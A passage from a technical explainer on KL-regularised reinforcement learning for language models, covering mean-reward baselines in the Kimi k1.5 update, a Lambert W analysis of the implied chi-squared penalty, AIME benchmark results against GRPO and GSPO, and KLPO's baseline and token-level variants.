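| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

At high temperatures, the gap between the mean reward and $V^*$ is roughly the variance of the rewards divided by $2\tau$, as Zhang shows, and the mean is a good approximation. At low temperatures, the mean is far below $V^*$ on hard prompts.

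The identity needs responses from the reference policy. If another model $\mu$ wrote them, the same averaging gives

$$V^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]+\tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

and the bracket can be negative. Suppose a much stronger model wrote the logged cover letters and users liked all of them. The mean reward would be 1, but $V^*$ would still be 0.41, because it depends on what the reference policy can do. So the mean can also be far too high when the log comes from a different model.

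### The update behind Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 without a value network. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the model's training update as a form of policy mirror descent, in which each round solves the KL-penalised problem with the previous round's policy as the reference.

1. Freeze a copy of the policy. This copy, $\mu$, is both the sampler and the reference.
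2. Sample a group of answers to each prompt from $\mu$ and score them.
3. Compute each group's mean reward $\bar r(x)$.
4. Train the policy for several updates on the squared residual

$$\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

This is DRO's loss with the mean reward $\bar r(x)$ in place of the value network's output. OAPL has the same structure but computes a log-partition from the group. According to Xu and colleagues, Moonshot AI also used the mean-reward version for its later model Kimi K2.

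In a blog post about their paper, Xu and colleagues say they found little open research comparing this update with methods such as GRPO, and that most discussions treated the update as a policy gradient with a KL penalty toward a periodically updated reference. They show that the mean-reward baseline changes the problem being solved.

### An extra penalty on large changes

Richemond and colleagues had already derived an implicit equation for the policy that DRO reaches with any fixed baseline. Put the mean reward into it, with the sampler as the reference. For the trained policy $\hat\pi$, the best-fitting baseline exceeds the mean reward by

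$$\kappa=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

Write $\rho(y)=\hat\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ for the factor by which training changes a response's probability. The implicit equation then reads

$$r(y)-\bar r-\tau\log\rho(y)=\kappa\,\rho(y).$$

The right-hand side would be zero with the correct baseline, but here every response has a positive residual, which is largest for the responses that gained the most probability.

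Xu and colleagues solve this equation using the Lambert W function, the inverse of $f(w)=we^w$. The steps are short. Let $w=(r-\bar r)/\tau-\log\rho$, so that the equation becomes $\tau w=\kappa\rho$. Since $\rho=e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}e^{-w}$, multiplying by $e^w/\tau$ gives

$$we^w=\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}.$$

Applying $W$ to the right-hand side recovers $w$, and the policy is

$$\hat\pi(y)=\mu(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{\tau}-W\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,e^{(r(y)-\bar r)/\tau}\right)\right).$$

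The probabilities must add up to one, which determines the remaining unknown, $\kappa$. For the cover letter, $\kappa$ is about 0.117. Good letters become 2.66 times as likely and bad ones 0.58 times as likely, the same figures as for a fixed baseline of 0.2 in the earlier analysis of DRO.

A second result gives the policy a more intuitive meaning. It is the exact optimum of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

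with $\kappa$ held at its solved value. To see why, consider moving a little probability from one response to another. At the optimum this can't help, so the reward minus the slopes of the two penalties must be the same for every response. The slope of the KL penalty is $\tau\log\rho$ plus a constant, and that of the chi-squared penalty is $\kappa(\rho-1)$. Setting $r-\tau\log\rho-\kappa\rho$ equal to a constant gives the implicit equation again.

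The KL slope grows with the logarithm of $\rho$, while the chi-squared slope grows with $\rho$ itself, so the added penalty most strongly restrains responses whose probability has greatly increased. With ratings of 0 and 1, this has the same effect as training at a higher temperature, because all good responses change by one factor and all bad ones by another. The equivalence fails for graded scores because the penalty restrains the best responses more than other good ones. Xu and colleagues point out that an existing method for learning from comparisons deliberately adds a chi-squared penalty to keep the policy from overfitting to its data.

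The strength $\kappa$ is not set by hand. A bound in the paper implies that $\kappa$ is at most $V^*-\bar r$, the amount by which the mean reward falls short of $V^*$. This gap is 0.21 for the cover letter. When ratings are 0 or 1, $\kappa$ approaches $p(1-p)$ as $\tau$ goes to zero, where $p$ is the success rate. The chi-squared penalty therefore remains when the nominal KL penalty has almost vanished.

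### Slow progress on hard prompts

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the update is most cautious when success is rare. This isn't obvious from the formula for $\kappa$, since $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is small, but the policy has to change more on a hard prompt. Moving all the probability onto the correct answers multiplies their probability by $1/p$ and makes the chi-squared divergence $(1-p)/p$. The penalty is then about $(1-p)^2/2$, which is close to its maximum of one half when $p$ is near zero.

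The effect is clearest for wrong answers. With the mean as baseline, a wrong answer's reward is only $p$ below the baseline, so at small $\tau$ training multiplies the answer's probability by about $e^{-p/\tau}$. With the correct baseline, the factor is far smaller, about $e^{-1/\tau}/p$. Solving the equations at $\tau=0.05$ gives the success rates below for one round of training with unlimited data.

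| Success rate before | After one round with $V^*$ | After one round with the mean reward | Wrong answers with the mean reward, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 38% | 0.63 |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 74% | 0.27 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 98.6% | 0.017 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.00005 |

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the correct baseline would be better. Real groups are small, so the choice depends on how well each baseline can be estimated.

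### What sixteen answers can estimate

For example, a model might produce one correct answer in a group of 16 on a problem it rarely solves, with $\tau=0.05$. Xu and colleagues compute each answer's baseline from the other 15, so the answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline. At the start of a round, the residuals are as follows.

| Baseline | Residual of the correct answer | Residual of each wrong answer | Total for the 15 wrong answers |
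|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | −0.07 | −1 |
| Estimated log-partition | 1 | −0.86 | −13 |

The mean reward balances the upward and downward pushes. With the estimated log-partition, the downward pushes are 13 times as strong in total, and the training target makes each wrong answer about 32 million times less likely. If the group contains no correct answer, the estimate is zero and the wrong answers receive no push. A single answer that happens to be right therefore determines whether wrong answers to the same kind of problem receive an enormous push.

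The log-ratio term does stop each push eventually, but at this temperature only after a huge change in probability.

Xu and colleagues' error bounds support the same conclusion. The log-partition estimate becomes reliable once a group has more than about $1/p$ responses, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. For a 5% success rate, that is 20 responses. In smaller groups, the mean reward has a smaller error. With larger groups or easier prompts, the log-partition estimate can have the smaller error, because the mean's error then depends mostly on $p/\tau$. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting $\tau$ to each prompt's success rate but leave that for future work.

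### Results on competition problems

Xu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on about 17,000 math problems. The latter is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each round split 16 responses to each of 512 prompts into 16 updates, so later updates used increasingly stale data. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

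GSPO, listed in the table, is a variant of GRPO designed for mixture-of-experts models. It uses importance weights for whole responses instead of single tokens. The on-policy run generated new responses for every update.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 17.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 7B, GSPO | 15.5 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 7B, on-policy | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
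| 7B, mean reward, $\tau=0.005$ | 19.7 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| 7B, mean reward, $\tau=0.01$ | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| 7B, mean reward, $\tau=0.02$ | 22.5 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 30B, GRPO | 36.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| 30B, GSPO | 53.3 | 34.6 | 44.0 |
| 30B, mean reward, $\tau=0.01$ | 50.0 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
| 30B, mean reward, $\tau=0.1$ | 50.8 | 37.2 | 44.0 |

The method beats GRPO by a wide margin at both model sizes. On the larger model it only ties with GSPO, so it isn't the only way to fix GRPO's poor performance on stale data. On the smaller model it roughly matches on-policy training. The middle temperature on the smaller model scored two points below the temperatures on either side, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise.

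The larger rounds cut total time per token by a factor of about 4.5 compared with on-policy training. Nearly all the saving came from text generation, which is more efficient in big batches. The time spent updating the model hardly changed.

GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so comparing its row with the mean-reward rows doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. A better test compares the mean reward with the estimated log-partition under the same loss. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training with the estimated log-partition was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much higher temperature, while training with the mean reward stayed stable.

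OAPL trained stably on stale data even though it estimated the log-partition from its own group. It can use a higher temperature for the estimate than for the loss, which moves the estimate toward the mean reward and avoids part of the problem.

The experiments also depart slightly from the theory because the code divides each response's loss by its length. This moves the minimum because the mean reward is not an exact baseline, so the Lambert W formula describes the trained models only approximately.

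### A baseline that follows the policy

Zhang starts from the same identity but keeps the KL term. KLPO also uses the sampler $\mu$ as the reference, because in large training systems the sampler is usually an older copy of the policy. Instead of fixing the baseline in advance, it uses the best-fitting baseline for the current policy, which can be written as

$$V^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

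This has the same form as the identity for $V^*$, with the current policy in place of the unknown optimal one. For the cover letter, its value rises from 0.20 to 0.41 during training, whereas Kimi's update keeps the baseline at 0.20 for the whole round. The group averages in TBA and GFlowRL include the missing term because, when the sampler is the reference, they average $r-\tau\log(\pi/\mu)$ instead of the reward alone.

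This baseline changes with the policy, which adds a term to the gradient, but the term cancels because the residuals average zero. If the model is flexible enough and the data cover every response, the minimum is the optimal policy, with no chi-squared penalty.

With one response per prompt, this baseline cancels the whole residual, as does any baseline fitted to a single response. Kimi's mean reward also fails, because the mean of one rating is the rating itself. Both baselines need information from other prompts.

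### Learning the baseline from single ratings

Zhang gives three recipes for getting that information from a shared network. In each, one response per prompt is one training example.

For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a classifier can be trained to predict the probability of a thumbs-up from the prompt. This prediction is then used as the success rate $p$ in the formula for $V^*$ with 0/1 ratings.

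For scores with a known maximum $M$, a network $m(x)$ can learn to predict $e^{(r-M)/\tau}$ with a squared-error loss. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the average of $e^{(r-M)/\tau}$ for each $x$, so the baseline is $\hat V(x)=M+\tau\log m(x)$. Subtracting $M$ keeps the training targets between 0 and 1. Training the network on $r$ itself would give the mean reward instead.

A value network can learn the baseline alongside the policy by predicting $r-\tau\log(\pi/\mu)$ while the policy trains on the same residual. This is close to DRO-V with the sampler as the reference, except that Zhang also weights each response by the inverse of its length. Zhang suggests using a small output layer on fixed features of the prompt, which would keep the value network's updates from changing the policy's weights.

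The first two recipes don't involve the policy, so the predictor, unlike FlowRL's partition network, can finish training before training the policy begins. Zhang also requires that the predictor never be trained on the rating it will be compared with, which splitting the logged data would ensure. Computing a prediction before the next update isn't enough if the predictor was trained on the same record earlier.

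It is easy to train a classifier and check it on held-out ratings, but the formula can magnify the classifier's errors. At $\tau=0.5$, predicting 25% for the cover letter instead of 20% raises the baseline from 0.41 to 0.48, which is tolerable. At $\tau=0.1$, predicted success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% give baselines of 0.31, 0.54 and 0.77. Distinguishing a prompt with a 0.1% success rate from one with a 1% success rate takes hundreds of ratings of similar prompts, so the recipe suits moderate temperatures best.

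Disagreement between users causes a larger error. Suppose every cover letter is equally good, and one user in five would like any given letter. The expected rating of every letter and $V^*$ are then both 0.2, so the policy has nothing to learn. The classifier would correctly predict 20%, but the formula would turn that into 0.41, and training would push every logged letter down by 0.21 on average. Predicting the exponential average has the same flaw, because it treats chance variation in ratings as a difference between responses.

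Zhang assumes that a response determines its reward, so the recipes are correct under the paper's assumptions, but Zhang describes the same error for an agent whose tools return random results. If the only possible action leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, its true value is one half, but the log-partition formula gives a higher number.

The third recipe avoids this flaw because its target contains the rating rather than its exponential, so random disagreement averages out. In the example with equally good letters, the network's output would settle at 0.2. This is a reason to prefer a jointly trained value network for user ratings, even though the classifier is simpler.

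When logs span several versions of a model, KLPO measures the log-ratio against the version that wrote each response, so each version has its own baseline and optimal policy. A single trained policy can't match all of them and ends up with a compromise that depends on how many responses each version contributed. DRO avoids this by using a single fixed reference policy, but the classifier recipe then needs that policy's success rate, which ratings of other versions' responses don't directly provide.

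### A token-level version without a normalizer

KLPO's main proposal removes the prompt's baseline altogether by treating each token as an action. Let $s$ be the prompt plus the text so far, and let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of token $a$: the expected reward if the sampler continues after $a$, minus the expected reward if it continues from $s$. The target for the next token is

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\tau}.$$

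Advantages average zero at every position under the sampler, so the mean term in the baseline formula vanishes. This leaves only $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ between two next-token distributions, which can be computed exactly.

The advantages are still unknown, but training can use the final reward in their place. Zhang centres each token's gradient as Marek and Ryabinin do, by subtracting the sampler's average gradient at that position. Write the result as $\tilde g(s_t,y_t)$. Training then follows

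$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\sum_t\left(r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)\tilde g(s_t,y_t)\right].$$

Since $\tilde g$ has mean zero under the sampler, subtracting a baseline from the reward changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. One response per prompt is enough for an unbiased gradient. Marek and Ryabinin multiply the centred gradient by the reward alone. KLPO also has a log-ratio term, which weakens the update as a token approaches its target probability, so training settles at a specific policy.

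That policy differs from $\pi^*$ because the advantages describe what happens if the sampler writes the rest of the text, whereas the soft values behind $\pi^*$ account for the rest improving too. In the cover letter example, users like 35% of the formal letters and 5% of the casual ones, so the two openings have advantages of 0.15 and −0.15. At $\tau=0.5$, the token-level target opens 65% of letters formally, compared with 71% for the optimal policy. If the rest of the letter counts as one more action, the overall success rate is 62% for the token-level target and 65% for the optimal policy.

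Using ordinary values also makes the network unnecessary. The reward of a finished response is an unbiased estimate of the sampler's expected reward from any point in that response, but not of a soft value, which depends on the average of the exponentiated reward. With fresh data, repeated rounds can make up for the weaker target because each new sampler produces better continuations. A fixed log doesn't allow this.

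The method also needs more than text and ratings, because centring the gradient requires the sampler's probabilities for all possible next tokens at every position. A company that still has the old model can recover them by running it over the logged text with the original sampling settings, without generating new responses. Zhang also describes less demanding options. Drawing a few extra tokens from the sampler at each position keeps the gradient unbiased but adds noise. Storing only the most likely tokens, or only the probability of the token that was written, gives an approximation. Adding a constant to every reward can then change the update, so the baseline matters again.

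Zhang proves these properties but leaves large-scale experiments to future work. It is therefore still unknown how much noise one final rating adds to the updates of a long response, and whether a value network would reduce that noise enough to be worth training.
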